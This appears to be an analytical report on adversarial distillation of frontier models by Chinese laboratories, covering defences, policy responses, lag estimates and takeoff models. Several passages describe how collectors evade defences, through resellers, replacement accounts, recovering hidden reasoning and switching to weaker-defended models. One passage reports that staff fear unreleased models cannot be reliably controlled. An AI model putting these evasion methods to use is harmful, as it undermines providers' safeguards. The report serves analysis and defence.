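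The defences cost Anthropic revenue. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from the networks involved, several times Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns. The difference may reflect growth since then, but resellers mix collectors' requests with those of unrelated customers, so the total probably includes much traffic that was never meant for training.

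Measures against distillation also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic reports that its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases. If that rate applies to individual requests, up to 1,000 in every million legitimate requests could fail. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so a customer blocked by mistake may have to pay without receiving an answer.

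Collectors appear to have gone elsewhere. International Business Times UK cites sources who said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. Later test results are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. GPT-6 Astra is the model named in the October reports. The test was internal, so it measures how well the models resist those attackers, not how much real collectors still obtain. But if Moonshot and DeepSeek did move from Claude to Astra, Anthropic's 90 to 99% figure overstates how much their total supply fell.

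### Terms of service and government action

Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal in itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates authorised from adversarial distillation in its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Both use the same technique, but adversarial distillation is done without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without its consent.

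Breaching those terms is primarily a contract matter, and no court has established that the 2026 accusations are true. Enforcement has been selective. Lambert recalls that academics and makers of open models in the United States worried about such clauses in 2022 and 2023, but says nobody had taken action against the smaller developers by February 2026. A company's fastest remedy is to close a customer's accounts, which works only until the customer opens new ones.

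Anthropic and OpenAI describe distillation of their models as a security issue as well as a property issue, because a student model may learn dangerous skills without the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic cites GLM-5.3, which it says Z.ai developed with cyber capabilities taken from American models. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. How much of the teacher's caution a student model keeps probably depends on the follower that trains it, since the Berkeley student models picked up some of ChatGPT's caution, while Zephyr wrote a scam message on request.

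The US government has so far relied mostly on warnings and information sharing. According to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, Kratsios' memo promised to tell American companies about foreign attempts at unauthorised distillation and to help them coordinate. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" when covert distillation amounts to intellectual-property theft. American firms need a licence to export controlled goods to companies on the Entity List. When Reuters asked for comment on 17 November, the Commerce Department pointed to earlier statements such as Bessent's and announced no new penalty.

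Other measures limit the accused companies without addressing distillation directly. Citing national security, the Trump administration has barred civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. On 16 November the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

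Anthropic argues that chip controls also hinder distillation, since collecting and using data on this scale takes advanced chips. Lambert thinks tighter controls make distillation more attractive, because a laboratory with more money than chips can use someone else's computing power by buying answers from a leading model. He still expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect than limits on distillation, because fully closing off a service that anyone can buy over the internet seems almost impossible to him.

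## How much time distillation saves a follower

If Lambert is right that limits on chips would slow followers far more than limits on distillation, a teacher's answers can't be saving them much time. But the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory describes the accused companies' development timelines as "significantly shorter". Neither gives a number of months. One way to approach a number is to measure how far behind the followers are, which can be done fairly well but bears on distillation only indirectly. Another is to estimate how much computing a teacher's answers replace, which addresses distillation itself but gives only rough results.

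### Lag and catch-up time

"Six months behind" can refer to either the lag or the catch-up time. The lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped improving.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader scores 160 on a capability scale and the follower scores 154. If the leader has been gaining 18 points a year, it passed 154 four months ago, so the lag is four months. If the follower gains only 12 points a year, it needs six months to reach 160. The two figures agree only when both developers gain points at the same rate.

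Analysts can measure a follower's lag from past results, but they have to forecast its catch-up time, which depends on the computing power, staff and data the follower will have. That data includes any answers the follower can still collect from a teacher model that is already at the level it is aiming for.

### How far behind the followers are

Most of the estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope $a_b$, which says how sharply scores rise around that point. A model with capability $C$ should then score

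$$\sigma\big(a_b\,(C - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function again. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so that they reproduce the published scores as closely as possible. Models don't all need to have taken the same tests. GPT-5 scores 150 on this scale, and GPT-4 about 126.

Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open model available that day and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was no better. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6. The frontier had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.5. Going by the scores alone, the lag was five months when K2.6 came out, and it grew by a day every day until a better open model appeared.

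Epoch's headline average lag of four months comes from a more lenient rule. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

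The average distance on a given day was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this with the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. scaling01 estimates that OpenAI gains 14.3 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take a little under seven months. Six months is therefore probably closer than four to what most people mean by a lag. The true figure may be higher still. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models.

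Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months, and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. This analysis treated scores within one point of each other as equal. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open, so the two studies cover many of the same models. Their estimates of seven and four months differ largely because they cover different periods and use different rules for comparing scores.

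Lag and catch-up time can be compared for Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. From early results, scaling01 calculated an ECI of 155.5 for K3. That score falls between those of two OpenAI models released in February and March, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. To estimate the catch-up time, scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese models to 161, the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The trend reaches that level in March 2027, or in late December 2026 if Moonshot keeps to its own steeper trend. Scaling01 counts from Mythos Preview's release in April and gets 11 or 8.6 months. This report counts from K3's release, which gives a catch-up time of about 7.7 or 5.3 months.

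The choice of index affects the measured lag as much as the choice of definition does. scaling01 put K3's lag at only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

None of these figures isolates distillation's contribution, because a lag reflects everything a follower has and lacks. Distillation's share is the difference between the actual lag and the lag the same follower would have had without a teacher, and nobody has observed the second. A steady lag could mean either that distillation does little or that followers distil more and more to make up for a growing shortage of chips.

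### How much computing a teacher replaces

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer at such a disadvantage can compensate by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on their models' outputs. Epoch AI considers training on outputs the most promising option and estimates that it could reduce the computing a follower needs several-fold, but calls the evidence patchy.

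Part of that evidence comes from the student models DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. The traces let them reach the same level with several times less pretraining compute, judging by their GPQA Diamond scores, or multiple orders of magnitude less, judging by their MATH scores. Epoch found the difference suspicious and looked for examples that cover a wider range of skills. DeepSeek's own experiment with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model showed that reinforcement learning could also have produced part of the MATH gain without a teacher.

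Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation but also changed other parts of the training recipe, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation saved. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

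The mini models are weak evidence of how much time distillation saves a follower. OpenAI, unlike a follower, has its teachers' weights and can use every probability they produce, and user votes are the kind of test that made the ChatGPT imitations of 2023 look better than they were. The two examples also measure different savings, since one model needed fewer tokens and the others need fewer parameters. Epoch acknowledges that it's unclear how either translates into compute.

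Epoch adds four caveats to its estimate:

- Distillation works less well as the student gets smaller. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of skills.
- Distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than elsewhere. OpenAI's mini models, for instance, are often worse at recalling facts.
- Leaders could keep their strongest models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers.
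- A follower still has to build environments and run reinforcement learning on its own model's attempts.

It concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. The saving can be much larger for a single narrow skill.

The cleanest experiments also used small students, so their results may not carry over to K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At that size, a teacher's text enters mainly after pretraining, and nobody has shown that it replaces most of a pretraining run. In his February piece for Interconnects, Lambert points to a more modest saving that would apply at any size, which is the computing a follower avoids by buying answers instead of generating its own. Generating such data for Olmo 3 took millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer and donated cloud credits.

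### From computing to months

A saving in computing is worth the time the follower would otherwise wait for its own resources to grow by that much. Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If it grows by a factor $g$ each year, it grows by $g^t$ in $t$ years. A follower that saves a factor $s$ can do today what it could otherwise do only when $g^t = s$, so

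$$\text{months saved} = 12 \times \frac{\ln s}{\ln g}$$

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective every year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and a threefold saving in compute saves a follower $12 \times 1.10 / 2.71 \approx 4.9$ months. The growth rates are round assumptions, and "threefold" is one reading of Epoch's "several-fold". The table shows the results for other values of both.

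| Saving in computing | Growth 6-fold a year (2 × 3) | Growth 15-fold (5 × 3) | Growth 30-fold (10 × 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.6 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 3-fold | 7.4 months | 4.9 months | 3.9 months |
| 5-fold | 10.8 months | 7.1 months | 5.7 months |
| 10-fold | 15.4 months | 10.2 months | 8.1 months |

Which column to use depends on whether one wants the lag or the catch-up time. The lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, so it depends on the leader's growth rate, while catch-up time depends on the follower's. Distillation therefore shortens catch-up time more for a developer whose growth is slowed by a shortage of chips. If export controls limited a Chinese company to doubling its computing each year while its algorithms improved threefold, the same threefold saving would shorten its catch-up time by more than seven months.

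In the middle column, a tenfold shortage of computing alone would put a follower about ten months behind. A threefold saving from distillation would cut the shortage to 3.3-fold and the lag to a little over five months, close to the lag Epoch and scaling01 measured. This match gives the estimate some support but doesn't confirm it, because any other threefold advantage would produce the same lag, and because Epoch's tenfold figure covers total spending on computing, much of which goes to experiments and serving customers.

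The formula also rests on assumptions that may well be false. It treats computing as the follower's only constraint and applies the same saving to all capabilities, although distillation helps far more in some domains than in others. It may also count some gains twice, because part of the yearly progress in algorithms may itself come from better synthetic data. The five-month gain happens only once, so a follower that gets a threefold saving from every new teacher stays about five months ahead of where it would otherwise be.

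### Time not spent on annotators

Distillation can also save time because the follower doesn't have to recruit people, write instructions for them or check their work. This saving doesn't depend on the growth of computing, and no developer seems to have published a measurement of it. The closest to direct testimony is Millidge's remark in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that working with human experts is slow as well as expensive.

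Meta collected human comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, over a little more than three months. A model could have made the same judgements in a small fraction of that time, though a follower would still have to train new versions of its assistant between rounds. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. Finding, testing and briefing a new group of human experts would surely take longer.

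How much sooner the developer can release a model depends on what else it is waiting for. If experts write their solutions during a three-month pretraining run, replacing them with a teacher model saves money but no time. If the model is ready and the data isn't, each week saved on data brings the release forward by a week. It would therefore be wrong to add three months for annotators to the five months from computing.

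Followers also spend some of the time they save on other work. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student worse for no obvious reason. A follower that collects outputs in violation of the leader's terms must also keep replacing the accounts it loses.

### The dispute over distillation's share

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has said that people rarely give quantitative support for their estimates of how much distillation matters, and this is true of the main positions.

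| Who | How much distillation explains | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | "core—not merely a supplement" of the accused companies' strategy | Scale and sophistication of the campaigns |
| A US official quoted by Reuters, November 2026 | The main reason the gap with China is narrowing | The government's own assessment |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | A several-fold saving in computing, short of a tenfold gap | A few published models and their benchmark scores |
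| Lambert, February 2026 | Useful, but not a crucial factor in Chinese post-training | Estimated token counts and experience with Olmo 3 |
| Millidge, June 2026 | Helpful but oversold; losing it would not do massive harm | The role of reinforcement learning, and R1-Zero |

The agencies' case is weakest where they conclude from the size of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' work. The amount of data a company collects is a poor measure of how much its model improved. By the estimate in the previous section, all the tokens in the February campaigns would have cost a few million dollars, which a developer might well spend on something only moderately useful. The agencies fairly point out that DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the value of any data it took from others.

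Lambert expects large gains where a laboratory has no data pipeline of its own, so his view is less dismissive than it may look in the table. He doubts, however, that these gains add up to an easily measurable time gap. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, written in May, he objects to the term "distillation attacks" but says that stopping the abuse of interfaces is important for keeping the American lead. The two pieces are compatible if the benefit is small on average but large in a few important areas.

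The disagreement is also partly about what "explain" means. Suppose a follower could get within 11 months of the frontier by itself, and within six with a teacher's answers. Distillation then explains very little of the model's total capability, since the follower did the pretraining and most of the reinforcement learning, but it removes nearly half of the frontier's lead. Millidge tends to argue the first way and Washington the second, and in this example both would be right.

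The gap may not even be narrowing. War on the Rocks calls distillation a major driver of the narrowing and cites the Arena leaderboard, where the gap between the top American and Chinese models fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. But Arena scores come from users' votes on answers, and distilled models have done well in such votes since Vicuna. On the ECI, the Chinese lag shrank after peaking at 14 months in 2024, but scaling01's trend lines for the two countries don't converge, and Epoch describes the lag of open models as roughly constant. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening.

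### Other reasons a follower might keep up

Chinese laboratories do a lot of their own research. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Kyle Chan describes DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computing and memory a model needs, and Moonshot's hybrid linear attention, which lets a model handle very long inputs with far fewer resources. Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek's design, so a method one follower publishes can help the others.

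Followers also learn from leaders without using their models' outputs. Epoch lists gossip, researchers changing jobs, and reconstruction from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less computing. Epoch still doubts that learning this way makes up for a tenfold shortage of computing. Leaders also learn from followers, especially those that publish their models. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need another three months to train a model with it.

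Chinese companies may have more computing power than outsiders assume, because they can rent chips abroad or smuggle them. They still face shortages, and Lawfare cites the long delay of DeepSeek's V4 as evidence that export restrictions are hampering Chinese developers. A change in chip supply could lengthen or shorten the lag even if distillation stayed the same.

A follower can also close in on a leader without distillation, because the last improvements are the hardest. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers as dividing their investment among several skills to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. If each further unit of investment in a skill brings a smaller gain, a developer that lags in that skill gains more from the same investment than the leader does, and the top of the leaderboard becomes crowded. In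 the paper's data from Arena and the model marketplace OpenRouter, developers improved more in categories where they were behind, which fits this account. The account doesn't include distillation, but the data can't rule it out, because a developer also has the most to learn from a teacher in the categories where it lags.

Training aimed at benchmarks makes a follower look closer to the frontier than it is. None of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for K3 tested long inputs, cybersecurity or serious mathematics. Scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for an unnatural acceleration in Chinese scores, and found that Chinese laboratories had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since sometime between about August and October 2025. But scaling01 doesn't trust this as an estimate, and says the acceleration could also come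 from benchmark-focused training, the relative ease of following, the choice of the two fastest laboratories, or luck. The acceleration doesn't appear on the ECI.

Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, about 11 times as many. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5, and Epoch scored it at 148.2, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. If algorithms improve threefold a year, half a year of progress explains a factor of about 1.7. That leaves a factor of nearly seven to be explained by some combination of distillation, Moonshot's own ideas, benchmark-focused training and errors in the estimates.

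The sevenfold difference is not a reliable upper limit on distillation's effect, because American models differ from one another in efficiency by more than that. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ operations, 86 times as many as K2.5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower. Epoch labels its figures for both GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

### What a cut in access would show

The best evidence would come from followers that lost access to their teacher models, and people disagree about what would happen to them. Axios reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that capabilities built on distillation may not last as detection improves. This must be a prediction about the next generation of models, since existing ones won't get worse. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told MeriTalk that the distillation campaigns "threaten to close the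 gap", which implies that stopping them would keep it open. Millidge expects Chinese progress to continue much as before.

A comparison between companies could help settle this. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a cut in distillation would hurt independent labs more than those inside large technology companies. If the independents fell behind labs such as Alibaba's after a cut, under the same chip controls, distillation would be the most likely reason. But Anthropic's largest accusation, in June, concerned operators linked to Alibaba, so Alibaba may have had as much to lose as anyone.

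The effect would also be slow to appear and hard to detect. Followers keep the data they already have, and can turn to open teachers or to another closed model with weaker defences. They would mainly miss whatever the newest closed models can do that older ones can't. If a teacher is worth five months, losing it completely should set back a company on Moonshot's trend of 13.8 ECI points a year by a little under 6 points. The 90% interval for K3's preliminary score is over 4 points wide, and Epoch's interval for GLM-5.1 is more than 9. Distinguishing a loss of that size from noise would take several models from several companies, and a loss half as large could easily go unnoticed.

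Leading companies already filter their models' answers about cyberattacks and about chemical and biological weapons, so a follower can't easily collect them. Scaling01 suggests testing Chinese models in these subjects, because a laboratory that relied on distillation should be weaker there than elsewhere. Early results for GLM-5.2 fit this prediction. The model is close to Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) on Z.ai's own coding results, but only matches Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in simulated network attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute. However, training aimed at the coding benchmarks could equally explain the six-month difference.

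However, a distilled model may sometimes outperform its teacher, although the White House memo of April said that models made by unauthorised distillation don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested GLM-5.1, which some people believe Z.ai distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, on ten private tasks that required finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, though not as well as the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The vulnerabilities weren't public, so Z.ai couldn't have trained for them. If Opus 4.6 was the teacher, GLM-5.1 must have got part of its skill elsewhere, most plausibly from reinforcement learning. That would support Millidge's account of where the large gains come from, at least in this domain.

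There are still no performance data from after the defences of 2026. Scaling01's analysis of K3 dates from July, before the agencies' advisory and before Anthropic announced that collection had fallen by 90 to 99%. Moonshot and DeepSeek have released new models since, but according to the reports about GPT-6 Astra, both had found another teacher model by then. A useful test needs a model whose post-training began after OpenAI had closed that route too, with scores on enough benchmarks, preferably private ones, to place it on the ECI.

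## What distillation would do to a leader's advantage during a takeoff

Analysts have so far measured lags only in years when people did most of the work of AI research. In a takeoff, AI systems would greatly speed up that research, with each generation of models helping to build the next. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, includes an example takeoff that lasts 18 months, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's forecasters give median estimates between 2027 and 2030 for the starting point.

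During a takeoff, a follower that trains on a leader's outputs would also speed up, because its teacher models would improve faster. But it would still have to wait for each new teacher model, and the leader would make more progress during that wait than before the takeoff.

### Where the follower's delay comes from

The follower's wait starts when the leading company finishes a model, which it may use internally for weeks or months before selling access. The table adds the follower's own steps, with invented durations that total six months.

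| Step | Months | Would better AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Leader uses the model internally | 2 | Perhaps not; safety concerns could lengthen it |
| Follower collects and filters answers | 0.5 | A little, but account bans and usage limits remain |
| Follower fine-tunes on the answers | 0.5 | A little; computing power sets the pace |
| Follower runs its own RLVR | 2 | Partly; environments get easier to build, but attempts still need chips |
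| Follower tests and releases the model | 1 | Partly |

MiniMax's one-day switch to a new Claude model and Olmo 3's nine days of post-training suggest that some of these steps can be much shorter. A follower whose base model is too weak to benefit from the new answers also needs a new pretraining run, which Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, takes three months.

Published lags are measured from the leader's release to the follower's, so they leave out the first row and would be four months in this example. The real delay could exceed six months, since a student doesn't usually match its teacher on the first try.

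### The same delay at a faster frontier

A fixed delay in months becomes a larger gap in capability when the frontier moves faster. At 15 ECI points a year, a follower six months behind trails by 7.5 points. If the frontier moved three times as fast and the delay stayed the same, the follower would trail by 22.5 points, nearly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. To hold the gap at 7.5 points, the follower would have to cut its delay to two months, but in the example above the leader's internal use alone accounts for two months of delay.

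A takeoff would probably also accelerate as it went on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the 18-month example with equations in which the leader's capability rises from 0 to 1 over the 18 months. It reaches 0.10 after six months, 0.29 after twelve and 0.5 after about 15, then rises to 1 in the last three. A follower that stayed exactly six months behind would therefore trail by 0.10 at month 6 and by 0.71 at month 18.

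Many benchmarks would not show this kind of gap. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that two developers' scores eventually converge on any measure with an upper limit, even if one developer's computing power keeps growing exponentially faster than the other's. The gap persists on most of the measures they discuss that have no upper limit, such as the length of task a model can complete.

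The logistic formula behind the ECI shows how both can be true at once. Suppose two models differ by 4 units of capability and every benchmark has a slope of 1. On a benchmark whose difficulty lies halfway between them, they score 12% and 88%. On one whose difficulty lies 4 units below the weaker model, they score 98.2% and 99.97%. These last two scores differ by less than two percentage points, but the weaker model makes over 50 times as many errors. The extra errors hardly matter to someone who checks every answer, but they matter a great deal to a company that wants a model to carry out weeks of research unattended.

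Leaders would also save on human data, because they can distill their own models with full access to the weights and reasoning traces. Epoch AI points out that a shortcut only helps a compute-poor developer keep up if it helps that developer much more than its compute-rich rivals. If models came to write nearly all the tasks, solutions and judgements, neither leader nor follower would need many annotators, so the follower would no longer gain an advantage by saving on them. It would still avoid repeating the leader's long search for solutions through reinforcement learning.

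### Catching up with a leader that stops

How long would a follower need if the leader stopped altogether? Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that the follower advances in two ways:

$$\text{follower's speed} = a + \delta G$$

Here $a$ is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, $G$ is its distance from the leader, and $\delta$ is the share of that distance that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion covers every route by which the leader's progress reaches the follower, including published ideas and theft as well as distillation. It is faster when the leader is further ahead, because there is more to copy, and slows to zero as the follower catches up.

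When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(a + \delta G)$$

Starting from a gap $G_0$, this gives

$$G(t) = \left(G_0 + \frac{a}{\delta}\right)e^{-\delta t} - \frac{a}{\delta}$$

The follower catches up when $G(t)$ reaches zero, which happens after

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

If the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, its lag was $L = G_0/(a+\delta G_0)$. Writing $u$ for $\delta G_0/a$, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt, and dividing $T$ by $L$ gives

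$$\frac{T}{L} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

So the lag and the catch-up time determine how much the follower depends on diffusion. If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is twelve, the ratio is 2 and $u$ is about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or 80%, of the follower's progress at the time of the halt.

The next table follows this case through the year. Distances are in months of progress at the speed both developers had before the halt, so the gap starts at 6 and the follower's speed at 1. That makes $a$ about 0.20 and $\delta$ about 0.133.

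| Months since the halt | Gap | Follower's speed | Share of progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

The follower covers more than two thirds of the distance in the first six months and takes another six to cover the rest, increasingly through its own work. If $\delta$ were half as large, catching up would take 16.3 months instead of 12. With no diffusion, it would take 29.5 months.

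These last figures assume that the follower's own research never speeds up. In Gan's full model, computing power keeps growing and better models make research more productive, so the follower makes faster progress on its own. Halving diffusion in that model extends the catch-up time from 12 months to only 14.9, and the model's equations give about 20 months without any diffusion. The full model is more realistic for a takeoff, and it makes cutting off diffusion look considerably less effective.

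The formula also helps compare restricting chips with restricting distillation. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, a 10% cut in either the follower's own research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. For larger cuts, the full model gives a catch-up time of 13.5 months if the follower's own research slows by a quarter, and 13.3 months if its research capacity grows half as fast. Gan doesn't model what any of these cuts would cost or whether a government could achieve them.

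Nor does the leader have to halt for the formula to be useful. If it advances at a steady speed $\nu$, the gap settles at the size that makes the follower just as fast, which is $(\nu-a)/\delta$, and the lag settles at

$$\frac{1}{\delta}\left(1-\frac{a}{\nu}\right)$$

In the worked case, tripling the leader's speed while $a$ stays the same increases the gap from 6 to 21 but the lag only from 6.0 to 7.0 months. A constant $\delta$ therefore produces a nearly fixed delay, but that constancy is an assumption of the model. In a real takeoff, $\delta$ could rise if AI made copying faster, or fall if leaders released less.

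### Where the inputs come from

The lag and the catch-up time are both judgements. AI Futures Project wrote that the American lead "seems like" four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It gave no calculation for either. Part of its reasoning was that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The 80% figure is therefore not independent evidence that diffusion is important, because that belief had already gone into the one-year estimate.

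Small changes in the assumed lag also make a large difference. The next table keeps the catch-up time at 12 months and uses the simple formula.

| Lag before the halt | Progress from diffusion | Catch-up time, $\delta$ halved | Catch-up time, no diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% | 18.6 months | 67 months |
| 6 months | 80% | 16.3 months | 29.5 months |
| 8 months | 58% | 14.5 months | 19 months |

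A follower could also lag by six months without depending on diffusion at all. Gan calculates that a follower keeping pace entirely through its own research would catch up in 6.0 months. Both kinds of follower would look the same on a chart of model releases until the leader stopped. The trend forecasts for Kimi K3 don't help distinguish them, because the forecasts extend progress that Moonshot made while its possible teachers kept improving.

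Nobody knows how much of $\delta$ comes from distillation, either. In the simple formula with a six-month lag, ending distillation would add 1.8 months to the catch-up time if distillation made up a quarter of diffusion, and 4.3 months if it made up half.

One piece of evidence counts against a strong pull from the frontier. Over a single month, Gan's rule says roughly that

$$\text{new level} = (1-\delta)\times\text{old level} + \delta\times\text{leader's level} + a$$

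so a developer's next model should be better when the best rival is better, even if its own last model was no different. Raman and colleagues looked for this in leaderboard data and found no evidence of it. The catch-up in weaker categories had more to do with how weak a developer's own previous model was than with how strong the rival was. The data mix leaders with followers and consist largely of users' votes, so a real effect on harder tasks could have escaped them. Still, a large $\delta$ ought to leave some trace.

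### If the leader keeps its best models to itself

A follower can distil only models it has access to. As long as leaders sell access to their best models, each release gives followers a better teacher, which helps them stay close. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), a general study of how records are broken, found that competitors set about 2.3 times as many records in phases when they could see the current best solution as in phases when they couldn't. In its model, the rate of record-breaking is proportional to $1/\ln n$ for people with access and $1/n$ for everyone else. As $n$ goes from 100 to 10,000, the first rate falls by half and the second by a factor of 100. Buying answers from a model gives a follower less than full access to the solution, so distillation probably falls between these two cases.

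Leaders have begun to hold models back. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies had stronger models they had not released. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, the internal debate includes whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that the unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones, and that one option is to offer them only through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications.

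The employees are concerned that nobody can reliably control these models, so protection against distillation would be a side effect, though it could be a large one. A follower that learned only from public models would fall behind by however long the leader kept its best model private, and comparisons of public models would not show this lag.

Followers also could not use a withheld model as a research assistant. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, says that Chinese laboratories collect the outputs of American models and also use the models as tools in their own AI research. In Gan's terms, a released model raises both $\delta$ and $a$. The effect on $a$ would grow during a takeoff, when the best models would do much of the research. Epoch, discussing leaders and followers in general, says the gains from running more of the best AI systems on one's own research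 may be noticeable today but are not "game-changing". It expects that to change within a few years, which could widen the gap even if the difference in computing stayed the same.

A company that sells no access to its best model gives up revenue that it needs for computing, so it would have to value the research lead or the reduction in risk more than that revenue. Theft could still eliminate its lead. AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from having security that would stop a determined state, and that China might therefore obtain superhuman systems right after an American company built them.

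*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assigns each route to an adequate substitute a rate per year, and the expected wait is one divided by the sum of the rates. Commey's illustrative total for a well-resourced adversary is 0.95, which gives an expected wait of 12.6 months. If distillation accounted for 0.10 of that total, blocking it would extend the wait to 14.1 months. If it accounted for 0.45, the wait would rise to 24 months. Blocking distillation can therefore add very little delay or a lot, depending on the adversary's other routes.

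In the model, restricting access also disadvantages defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, because they have fewer ways round the restriction than adversaries do. With Commey's rate of 0.70 for defenders, half would have a substitute after a year, compared with 61% of adversaries. Giving selected defenders early access can help, but only if they put protections in place before an adversary gets a substitute and before the model's public release. Mythos Preview is an encouraging case. Anthropic says Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Commey stresses that none of this proves open release is better, because it would also help people who have no other route to a dangerous model.

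### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

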